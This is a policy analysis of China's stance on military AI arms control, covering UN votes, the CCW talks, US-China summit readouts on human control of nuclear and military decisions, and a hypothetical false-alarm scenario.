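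The abstention seems odd at first, because China had agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Australia even told the committee that Mexico's text supported the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

But the resolution covers more than the decision to launch. A government could leave that decision to its president and still use AI to interpret radar signals, route messages or track which missiles are ready. The Assembly wanted humans to control and oversee those systems too, without defining what this would require. Switzerland voted for the text but regretted that it did not address the particular problems of human control over nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

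China was one of the countries that explained their votes on Mexico's text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Australia and Iran both welcomed the resolution partly because they thought it encouraged transparency. On a different nuclear resolution, from Japan, China objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said each country should disclose information voluntarily, in a way that suits its forces and security. This position suggests a possible motive for its vote on Mexico's text. China relies on hiding its nuclear forces, so it may not have wanted to encourage questions about how its command systems work.

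Other countries had reasons that could also appeal to Beijing. India abstained because it thought AI might improve nuclear command systems and did not want to stigmatize the technology as a whole, though it said humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. Russia argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves, and that countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control.

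China would have given up little by voting for Mexico's text, which Mexico stressed created no new process and needed no money. China could have voted yes and attached a statement of what it understood by "human control and oversight", but it abstained.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI outside the UN in 2023. At the first, in The Hague in February, China and the United States signed a short "Call to Action". It asked governments to develop and use military AI responsibly and said that people should remain responsible for decisions. It did not prohibit any weapon or set up a way to check compliance.

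At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the hosts offered a longer "Blueprint for Action" with more detail on assessing risks and keeping people in control. The United States and about 60 other countries supported it. China sent a delegation but did not sign. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

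The Seoul document was still voluntary, so a fear of legal obligations is not enough to explain China's refusal. Beijing may have disliked the document's greater detail. It may also have objected to the hosts, since the Netherlands and South Korea are American allies and China generally wants the UN to lead on rules for AI. The American refusal in 2026 made China's refusal that year less conspicuous, but it can't explain China's refusal in 2024, when Washington signed.

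### "When the conditions are mature"

About a week before the First Committee's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, China promised to support a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", that is, once countries agree on a description of the weapons and the scope of the rules. In the same statement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its delegation called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons.

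Agreeing on definitions first would help prevent later disputes about whether a country had broken the treaty. But governments can settle definitions while they negotiate the other terms. The countries that banned cluster munitions in 2008 argued until the last days of their conference about which weapons to include, and exempted some weapons that contained fewer than ten small bombs and met other technical conditions. The bargaining helped them agree because a country could accept a broader definition in return for an exemption or more time. A country that insists on settling definitions first can delay the negotiations for as long as it disagrees with the others.

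China has been less patient about space. In 2008 it joined Russia in proposing a draft treaty against placing weapons there. The United States, Britain and France object that the draft neither defines a space weapon properly nor provides a reliable way to verify compliance, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). China has continued to support the treaty despite this disagreement. The cases differ, since a satellite is easier to identify than a line of code that lets a drone fire, but the comparison suggests that whether Beijing considers conditions "mature" depends partly on whether it favors the treaty likely to result.

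The September 2026 working definition of autonomous weapons seems to meet part of China's condition. The expert group's text had the support of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they have yet to agree on the scope of the rules.

### Why the CCW suits China

The Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few powerful countries. In December 2025, 164 of the 177 countries that voted or abstained (about 93 percent) supported the resolution on autonomous weapons. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single member could have blocked it.

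This veto gives China influence over a treaty's wording. Even without the veto, China could stay out of a treaty, because no country can be forced to join one. But a treaty written outside the CCW might still make weapons that the PLA wants look unacceptable and make them harder for Chinese companies to export. In the CCW, China can block wording that would have these effects before a text is agreed.

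In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to restrict landmines, and China accepted the restrictions. Countries that wanted a complete ban negotiated one outside the CCW the following year, but China, the United States and Russia have never joined that treaty.

Supporters of the CCW can also point to recent withdrawals from the landmine ban. Bjertén and Varella describe how Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were withdrawing in 2025, citing their defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine. A country may give up a weapon more readily if its most dangerous neighbour has to do the same. A treaty on autonomous weapons without China, Russia and the United States would be weak in this respect from the start, because its members would give up weapons that those three could keep.

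Campaigners answer that waiting for these powers has produced years of talk and no treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states, without naming China, of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Her charge is easiest to support against countries that openly block proposals, but the rule also lets a country with doubts keep quiet, because another member may block the proposal first.

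China may still join a treaty after abstaining on it in the UN General Assembly, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. The Assembly adopted that treaty by a vote in 2013, after three countries had blocked consensus. China abstained but joined in 2020, a year after the Trump administration renounced the American signature.

### The November 2026 review conference

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years. Supporters of a treaty had high hopes for the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, because the expert group had just agreed on its text and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not China, proposed starting negotiations on rules to stop or limit killing by machines without human control, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks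 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those that objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia. The talks ran past their planned end into the early hours of 21 November.

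The members finally agreed that the expert group would spend two years "elaborating" an instrument. The verb mattered because a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to seek a binding agreement, whereas the group can elaborate an instrument without first deciding its legal force. The group will also recommend what that force should be, and a binding protocol is one option, Anews reported.

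Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because members have told the group to produce an instrument for the first time, but they could spend two years on it and end up with voluntary guidelines.

Any country could have blocked the mandate by objecting, so its adoption means that China accepted it. The accounts of the conference do not list China among the countries that resisted or describe it as pressing for a treaty. China's acceptance is weak evidence of what it wanted, because Russia and the United States accepted the same compromise after opposing stronger language.

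The result closely matches China's stated position, because the work stays in the CCW and members can settle the scope before deciding whether the rules will be binding. China may have argued for this outcome, or it may have benefited from other countries' objections. Supporters of a treaty would learn more about China's position if Russia and the United States dropped their opposition, because China would then have to back a binding protocol or block it openly.

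Even without such a change, the next two years will test China's condition. If the group agrees on which weapons to ban and which to regulate, Beijing will have both agreements it asked for in 2025. It could still say that other conditions are not mature, but it would have to name them.

### The American shift

In 2023 and 2024 the United States had a more cooperative record than China. It voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China abstained, and signed the Seoul declaration, which China did not sign. In 2023 it also issued its own political declaration on responsible military AI and persuaded dozens of countries to join, though China did not. But that declaration was voluntary, and the United States still opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

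The United States voted for the resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, but voted against the new version in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. American diplomats said it risked leading to a global system of "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. They also called an attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Bjertén and Varella list several other disarmament texts that the United States opposed that year after previously supporting them or abstaining, so the shift went beyond military AI.

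The resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges, so the objection about control makes more sense as an objection to where those exchanges might lead than to the exchanges themselves. A similar concern may explain China's caution about the autonomous weapons resolutions, but Beijing has expressed that caution by abstaining and setting conditions for a treaty.

By the end of 2025, China looked more willing than the United States to negotiate on military AI, mostly because the US position had changed. China had still abstained on autonomous weapons, as it had in 2023.

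American officials reject the comparison. According to UN Transcripts, the United States told the First Committee in November 2025 that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War and could not claim to be preventing an arms race. The build-up is a good reason to doubt that China's votes show general restraint, but it does not explain why the United States voted against discussing military AI when it had supported a UN resolution on the subject a year earlier.

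## What have China and the United States agreed about human control of military AI?

China and the United States have also discussed AI directly, outside the UN. Their most specific written commitment on its military use dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi met Biden's successor, Donald Trump, three times in 2026. Those meetings led to a dialogue on AI, a planned channel for reporting incidents and, according to one American official, a broader promise about military decisions.

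After such meetings, each government usually publishes its own account, or "readout", and chooses what to include. A point in both readouts is therefore better evidence of agreement than a point in only one.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Complaint about American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
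| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | More dialogue on AI, which must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (in a television interview only) | AI must always stay under human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

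The Geneva talks were the first formal talks on AI between the two governments. They produced no agreement, and observers did not think the officials had discussed nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary included the nuclear point too, Asia Financial reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by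 APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

China agreed to this while earlier official talks on nuclear arms were stalled. The statement was much easier for Beijing to accept than negotiations over its growing arsenal, because it did not limit the number of warheads or provide for inspections.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef exports and rare earths among the results, but not AI. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026).

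In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Washington came away "advertising deals" and Beijing "advertising a doctrine". The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that both governments used. "Strategic stability" usually refers to nuclear weapons, but here it describes the whole relationship, including trade, so the phrase is not a commitment about AI or nuclear weapons.

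Washington took more interest in the autumn. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for talks that were mainly about trade. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

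Xi went to the White House four days later. The American fact sheet on his visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for systems far more capable than people, so the title makes the dialogue sound narrower and more futuristic than it is.

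The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the new name (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted it. On 28 September Guo still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

The Chinese readout of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, put more weight on principle. It included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control" and a promise to work together to prevent misuse. Xi's public remarks in Washington were about developing AI for people's well-being, not about weapons. The incident channel is better documented than the new name, since Chinese media also describe it. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) mentions the agreement to set up a channel for "AI-related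 incidents".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not mention the armed forces in that passage.

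The military promise comes from Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments did not include this in any written statement after the talks, the American broadcaster VOA reported. Trump gave a vaguer summary, saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

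Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did approve a joint declaration that day. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Greek news site Newsbomb, which published a translation, noted that the declaration did not mention AI.

Bessent's account may well be right, since it fits Xi's general remarks. But those remarks could also describe a rule for chatbots, so they don't confirm it.

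Bessent also varied the scope of the promise during the interview. He first applied it to "any" military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions of the promise would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack on an island and sends 200 drones, which then choose their own targets. The general has kept the last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version would also require a person to be involved each time a drone picked a target. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who watches a screen and can't stop the attack is arguably involved.

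### What the nuclear statement leaves out

The 2024 statement is clearer than Bessent's promise, but it applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that let software launch a nuclear missile without human approval would clearly break it. Neither government is known to want such a system, and the word "maintain" implies that humans already have this control.

Before leaders decide, people and machines have to detect a possible attack, identify it and alert them. Advisers then present options, such as which targets to hit and how long the leaders can wait. After the decision, a communications network carries the order to submarines and missile crews. AI could do much of the work at each of these stages without violating the statement. Mexico's 2025 UN resolution, on which China abstained, also demanded human oversight of the systems used at these stages.

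The sentence on nuclear weapons also doesn't cover conventional weapons. The separate line about "prudent and responsible" development does, but it doesn't rule out any weapon, and each government can decide for itself what is prudent. An AI-planned attack on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces would therefore be compatible with the nuclear sentence, even though it might lead to nuclear war.

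The sentence from Lima doesn't settle whether orders given in advance count as human control. Suppose a leader tells a computer to launch if an attack destroys the capital and nobody responds for an hour. A human would have made the decision, perhaps years earlier, but no human would be deciding at the moment of launch.

### A false warning

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. The following scenario is invented.

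In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese satellite detects several bright flashes of sunlight reflecting off high clouds over the American Midwest, and the detection software classifies them as missile launches. A second program, which combines intelligence from many sources, receives the alert. It has already recorded that two American submarines have left port and that some air crews have had their leave cancelled. Without the alert, it would have classified both as ordinary precautions in a crisis, but now it reports them as preparations for an attack.

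A planning program then estimates how many Chinese missiles would survive and ranks the options. Because its designers set it to preserve as many missiles as possible, it ranks an immediate launch first and waiting last. A language model summarizes all this in one page, which China's leader has eight minutes to read. The leader asks two generals, who have read the same page, for their views and then orders a launch.

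A human made the decision, as Biden and Xi said a human should, but machines had selected every fact on the page and made an error in the most important one.

An example shows why the second report is so dangerous. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour of the crisis is 1 in 1,000. The detection software catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours without an attack. In a million hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the software would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about 999 false alarms in the other 999,000 hours. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is 990 ÷ (990 + 999), or about 50%.

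The intelligence program can help if it works independently of the alarm. Suppose that it then reports preparations in 99% of real attacks and 5% of other cases. When its report matches the alarm, about 980 real attacks remain against 50 false alarms, and the chance of an attack rises to about 95%. But if the program reports preparations because it has received the alarm, it will do the same for false alarms. Its report then adds nothing, and the chance is still 50%. The leader sees that both systems indicate an attack but can't tell whether the program's report was independent.

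The Soviet Union had a similar alarm in September 1983, when its warning satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He correctly reported a false alarm; the satellites had detected reflected sunlight. Petrov could make this judgment because he saw the number of missiles and could compare the satellite report with the radar data. A summary that gave him only "attack under way, 97% confidence" would have left out the number that made him suspicious.

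Liao worries that, without clear limits, commanders will come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Presidents could do the same, perhaps more readily, because they rarely practise reading warning data.

AI could also make false alarms less common. Computers have processed warning data for decades, and better software might recognize the sunlight or flag a five-missile attack as implausible. The danger in the invented case comes mostly from how the programs are connected and how little time the leader has. A government could keep one source of warning separate from the shared software, show leaders the original data and list waiting as a serious option. It could also rely on submarines and mobile launchers that would survive an attack, so that nobody had to decide in eight minutes.

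China and the United States have not publicly agreed to do any of this. The US Department of War believes that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That may leave Chinese leaders less time to decide whether to launch.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Lonergan, a political scientist, argues that the new dialogue and incident channel are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's work on AI, change the balance of power between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation.

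She looks to the Cold War for guidance but warns that both the politics and the technology are different now. The history does show how much the two kinds of agreement can differ. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles and let inspectors watch them being destroyed. The hotline they had set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, only let their leaders exchange messages quickly and didn't remove any weapons.

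A less famous 1971 agreement is a closer match for the AI channel. Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create such a risk. Governments owned all the weapons, and everybody knew roughly what a nuclear accident was.

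AI is harder on both counts. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an "incident". A private company may also know about one before its government does. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other country. He suggests a likely trigger would be an autonomous program that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country.

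Lonergan's classification fits the dialogue and the channel well, but fits the promises about human control less well. If arms control includes agreed limits that aren't binding, the nuclear statement is a weak form of it, because it rules out one use of AI. Bessent's promise would be one too, if China confirmed it. Neither includes verification, so both depend on each government wanting to keep people in charge.

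Brookings separates measures that make a military AI crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once it has begun. A dependable rule on human control would make a crisis less likely, while a hotline mostly limits the harm. A country needs both, since a hotline is of little use if the leader has already ordered a launch.

The two governments also want different things from their talks. Guo said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that dialogue with Washington was part of that effort. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A modest exchange of information may be all that suits both. Even this has taken years. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* had already urged the two countries in 2023 to develop shared confidence-building measures.

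### What a hotline can do

A hotline is most useful for explaining something the other side can already see and might misunderstand. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Washington sent aircraft to the scene and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the aircraft for an attack on Egypt. An AI channel could work the same way if a software fault turned an American drone towards a Chinese base.

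The Chinese side would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since an attacker could make the same excuse. Washington could support its explanation with data from the drone's computer, but the data might also help the PLA defeat other drones of that type. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

There is also a good chance that Chinese officials will not answer. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach them. In August 2022 Beijing cut several military channels to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and it refused American calls again after the balloon incident six months later. The two armed forces had resumed high-level contacts, including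 between regional commanders, by the time of the Lima meeting, but Beijing had shown that it would cut such contacts in protest.

American officials tend to see military contacts as a safety measure that is most useful when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have often treated them as a product of good relations. Some Chinese officials also worry that a hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast by making each risk look more manageable. Carla Freeman has warned that Beijing may also take days to agree on a response.

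An AI incident would make the delay worse because officials might not know what had happened. If a Chinese program broke into an American power company, the ministry that answered the call might have to ask a PLA unit, a university and several companies whether the program was theirs. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Someone would first have to recognize that the incident affected those systems.

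### Did the dialogue meet in November?

China's commerce ministry said the September talks in New York were the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, so the New York talks were the first only under this arrangement.

On 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had then set the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through the same trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin still described the session as forthcoming. Both reports appeared before the planned date, so they can't show whether the session took place or who attended.

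In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the Chinese side hoped to discuss. The account wanted the two countries to define a "major risk" and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. Its list doesn't mention weapons. Bessent's plans were similar. He said in a speech on 10 November that he hoped to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the danger of terrorists or criminals getting help with cyber or biological weapons.

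No public account shows the PLA taking part in the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as participants in New York. The article doesn't list the full delegations, so an officer could have attended, but trade officials led both sides. Vice-Premier He can report to Xi, who commands the PLA, but cannot himself order it to keep a person in charge of a drone. Bessent has no authority over American forces either.

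In a May 2026 commentary, CNAS called military AI the issue on which China and the United States could most easily make progress, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Their armed forces could discuss it through their own channels, which in 2024 included regular talks on defence policy and safety at sea. During his September visit to Washington, Xi called for regular military communication, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* He did not propose in those remarks that AI be on the agenda.

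## How can China pursue military AI and arms control at the same time?

China's warnings about military AI and its orders to build more of it often come from the same institutions. On 10 March 2026 a military spokesman named AI as a priority for new defence spending. The next day the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that military AI could lead to "technological runaway" and compared the danger to the film *The Terminator*.

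Hypocrisy is one possible explanation, but there are at least five others, and several of them could be true at once.

### Three officials in 2026

Jiang Bin was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. According to TRT World, he objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said people must control all the weapons concerned. He also opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance". That objection concerns the size of a rival's advantage, so it would apply even to weapons under full human control.

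Defence Minister Dong Jun made a milder appeal at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing on 16 September. The Straits Times reported that he asked governments to "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing and the establishment of rules" and mentioned space and the deep sea as well as AI. In the same speech, he offered more cooperation on equipment and technology to countries that needed it.

A year earlier Dong had told the same forum that "the stronger China's military, the stronger the force restraining war", according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025). If he believes this, he can support both military AI and arms control without contradiction, because a better-armed PLA would prevent wars and international rules would prevent accidents. Most defence ministers hold a similar view of their own forces.

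Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on 13 September in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He listed six kinds of danger from AI, the last of which was the change in "military struggle". His main example of this change was the American and Israeli war with Iran. He wrote that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely holds the initiative on the battlefield, according to UDN's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*.

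Chen's remedies included closer monitoring of AI risks, new laws, more research on chips, and "a fair and open international AI rules system", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The remedies it reports do not include a limit on weapons. Chen's article opens by pairing innovation as "the primary driving force" with security as "the baseline requirement", in David Cowhig's translation (2026).

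### Fear of falling behind

A government can fear an arms race and still take part in it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua sees this security dilemma in the rivalry over AI. Gregory Allen wrote in his study for CNAS that "lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them is a common story". He thought China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons was better evidence that its officials were insincere than its weapons programmes, which he did not consider proof.

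A contributor to PLA Daily wrote in May 2020 that AI was not yet reliable enough for war, but that countries would take the risk anyway because it could bring a strategic advantage and no great power dared to fall behind. The contributor called this a "prisoner's dilemma". Huang Zhong, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argued the same year that intelligent weapons would worsen the security dilemma and make a new arms race unavoidable.

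If fear is the motive, both Chinese warnings and Chinese military efforts should increase after American advances. The timing fits this explanation. Jiang Bin spoke up after the reports about the Pentagon. In June, Xinhua carried a commentary by Liu Chong, a scholar at a Beijing think tank, on the responsibilities of great powers. It began with the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" force and its agreements with leading technology companies.

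On 23 April, however, PLA Daily concluded from the war with Iran that the shift to AI-enabled combat was unavoidable and that the PLA needed to make it, according to UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*. Trivium China (2026) judged that the war was increasing Beijing's sense of urgency about military AI.

Timing can't show whether China's statements reflect fear or propaganda, however, because a government that only wanted to embarrass Washington would speak up at the same moments. Chinese defence journals are better evidence, because their contributors express fear of both escalation and falling behind, and they have no foreign audience to impress.

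AI makes the security dilemma worse because outsiders have trouble telling civilian work from military work. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), argues that this difficulty depends on the country as well as the technology. Foreigners will be more suspicious if private companies have to serve the state's aims, and if civilian and military industry are closely connected. A foreign government can't be confident that a face-recognition company in such a country will have no military customers next year, even if it has none today.

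Xi's policies, including military-civil fusion, have strengthened both connections. Kot traces how the United States moved from blocking sales to particular military buyers towards restricting advanced chip sales to all of China. Beijing sees many of these controls as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which gives it another reason to enlist civilian companies. China has therefore helped create some of the pressure it objects to. Kot acknowledges the limits of a single case study, and the thesis explains American reactions better than Chinese motives.

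### Slowing a stronger rival

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a much less sympathetic view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They give two reasons why Beijing would want international limits on AI.

One reason, they argue, is that China intends to cheat. The United States and its allies enforce treaties through their own courts, so American companies would mostly obey, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. The other reason is that China is behind in leading AI models and the chips that run them, so "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage," they write.

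The accusation of cheating fits China's record poorly. A government that planned to ignore its promises would have no reason to avoid making them, yet China has mostly avoided commitments on military AI. It has abstained in most UN votes on autonomous weapons and refused to sign the last two summit declarations on military AI, even though they were voluntary. Dodge and Hochberg take their examples of cheating from outside military AI, citing Chinese conduct under trade agreements, German rearmament after the First World War, and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They may still be right about how China would behave under an AI treaty.

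There is better evidence that China wants to slow the United States. Jiang Bin complained about American dominance as well as about algorithms. Chen called for international rules and also opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers", and earlier in the article he criticized foreign restrictions on technology. Meeting these demands would limit what the United States can do with its lead and make it easier for China to catch up.

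At least one writer in the army's newspaper openly treats rules as a way to compete. In July 2026 PLA Daily published an essay under the name Jun Tan on "rule warfare", the use of international rules to restrict a rival's freedom and increase one's own advantages. The essay lists arms control among the fields where this happens. Jun mostly accuses unnamed powerful countries of the practice, but also thinks countries that started later can fight back with new rules, new standards and coalitions. The term for this is *wandao zhiheng*, or "counterbalancing on the curve", which closely resembles the PLA's older slogan about overtaking on the curve.

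China's formal proposals would do little to slow the United States, though. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons covers machines that hardly any army wants, and it would not stop American laboratories from training models. A country using arms control to hold back a rival would probably target the rival's strengths and protect its own. China's definition of autonomous weapons does exclude the cheap attack drones that Chinese factories are good at making, but the ideas that would hurt American strengths most, such as limits on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems, have come mainly from scholars.

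Dodge and Hochberg predict that China will join an AI agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage. This prediction is hard to test, because a critic could find some Chinese advantage in any agreement that Beijing signed. A rule that prevented an accidental war would also benefit China, without weakening the United States.

### Different ministries, different jobs

Diplomats, spies and soldiers describe AI differently. The Straits Times reported that the Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. Chen's Ministry of State Security has done intelligence and counter-intelligence work since it was created in 1983, according to China Leadership Monitor, so he looks for enemies. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political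 control, technological independence, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

The division of labour cannot fully explain China's position, because the Defence Ministry and PLA Daily each have two messages. On 24 October 2026 PLA Daily encouraged readers to seize the moment for military intelligentization, beginning with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes the way armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will. On 3 December the newspaper argued that human wisdom was irreplaceable in decisions about war, because people understand complicated situations, make moral judgements and bear the final responsibility.

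Xi has also sent both messages. In July he told the Politburo to expand the use of unmanned and intelligent technology, and in November he told Trump that AI must always remain under human control. Poor coordination between ministries can't explain this combination, because both messages came from Xi and the ministries all answer to him. The division of labour probably does explain differences in tone, such as Chen sounding more alarmed about foreign spies than about drones.

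### Machines that obey the Party

The Party works hard to ensure that generals obey it, and it has the same reason to worry about machines. If this worry is an important motive, Chinese officials would likely be strict about who commands an AI weapon but more relaxed about what the weapon does within its orders. They would also likely resist foreign inspections, which would give outsiders some influence over the Party's forces.

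Much of the evidence fits this explanation. UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* reports that Chen's first remedy for the dangers of AI was to "uphold the Party's overall leadership", including its control of the internet and data. The headline of an October 2026 Japanese article, Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, refers to the Party's lingering distrust of AI even as the PLA hurries to introduce AI weapons.

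Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interprets Chen's article as a warning to foreign rivals and Chinese companies before the September talks with the United States. The message, he says in World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, is that Beijing will not compromise on data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. On this reading, China could easily promise to keep people in command but would not let Americans look at the software.

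Chen wrote mostly about rumours, hackers and spies, so his article is indirect evidence about weapons. The Party's wish for control helps explain why Beijing is comfortable with the phrase "human control". It does not explain why Beijing wants to negotiate, since China can control its own machines without a treaty.

### An audience in the developing world

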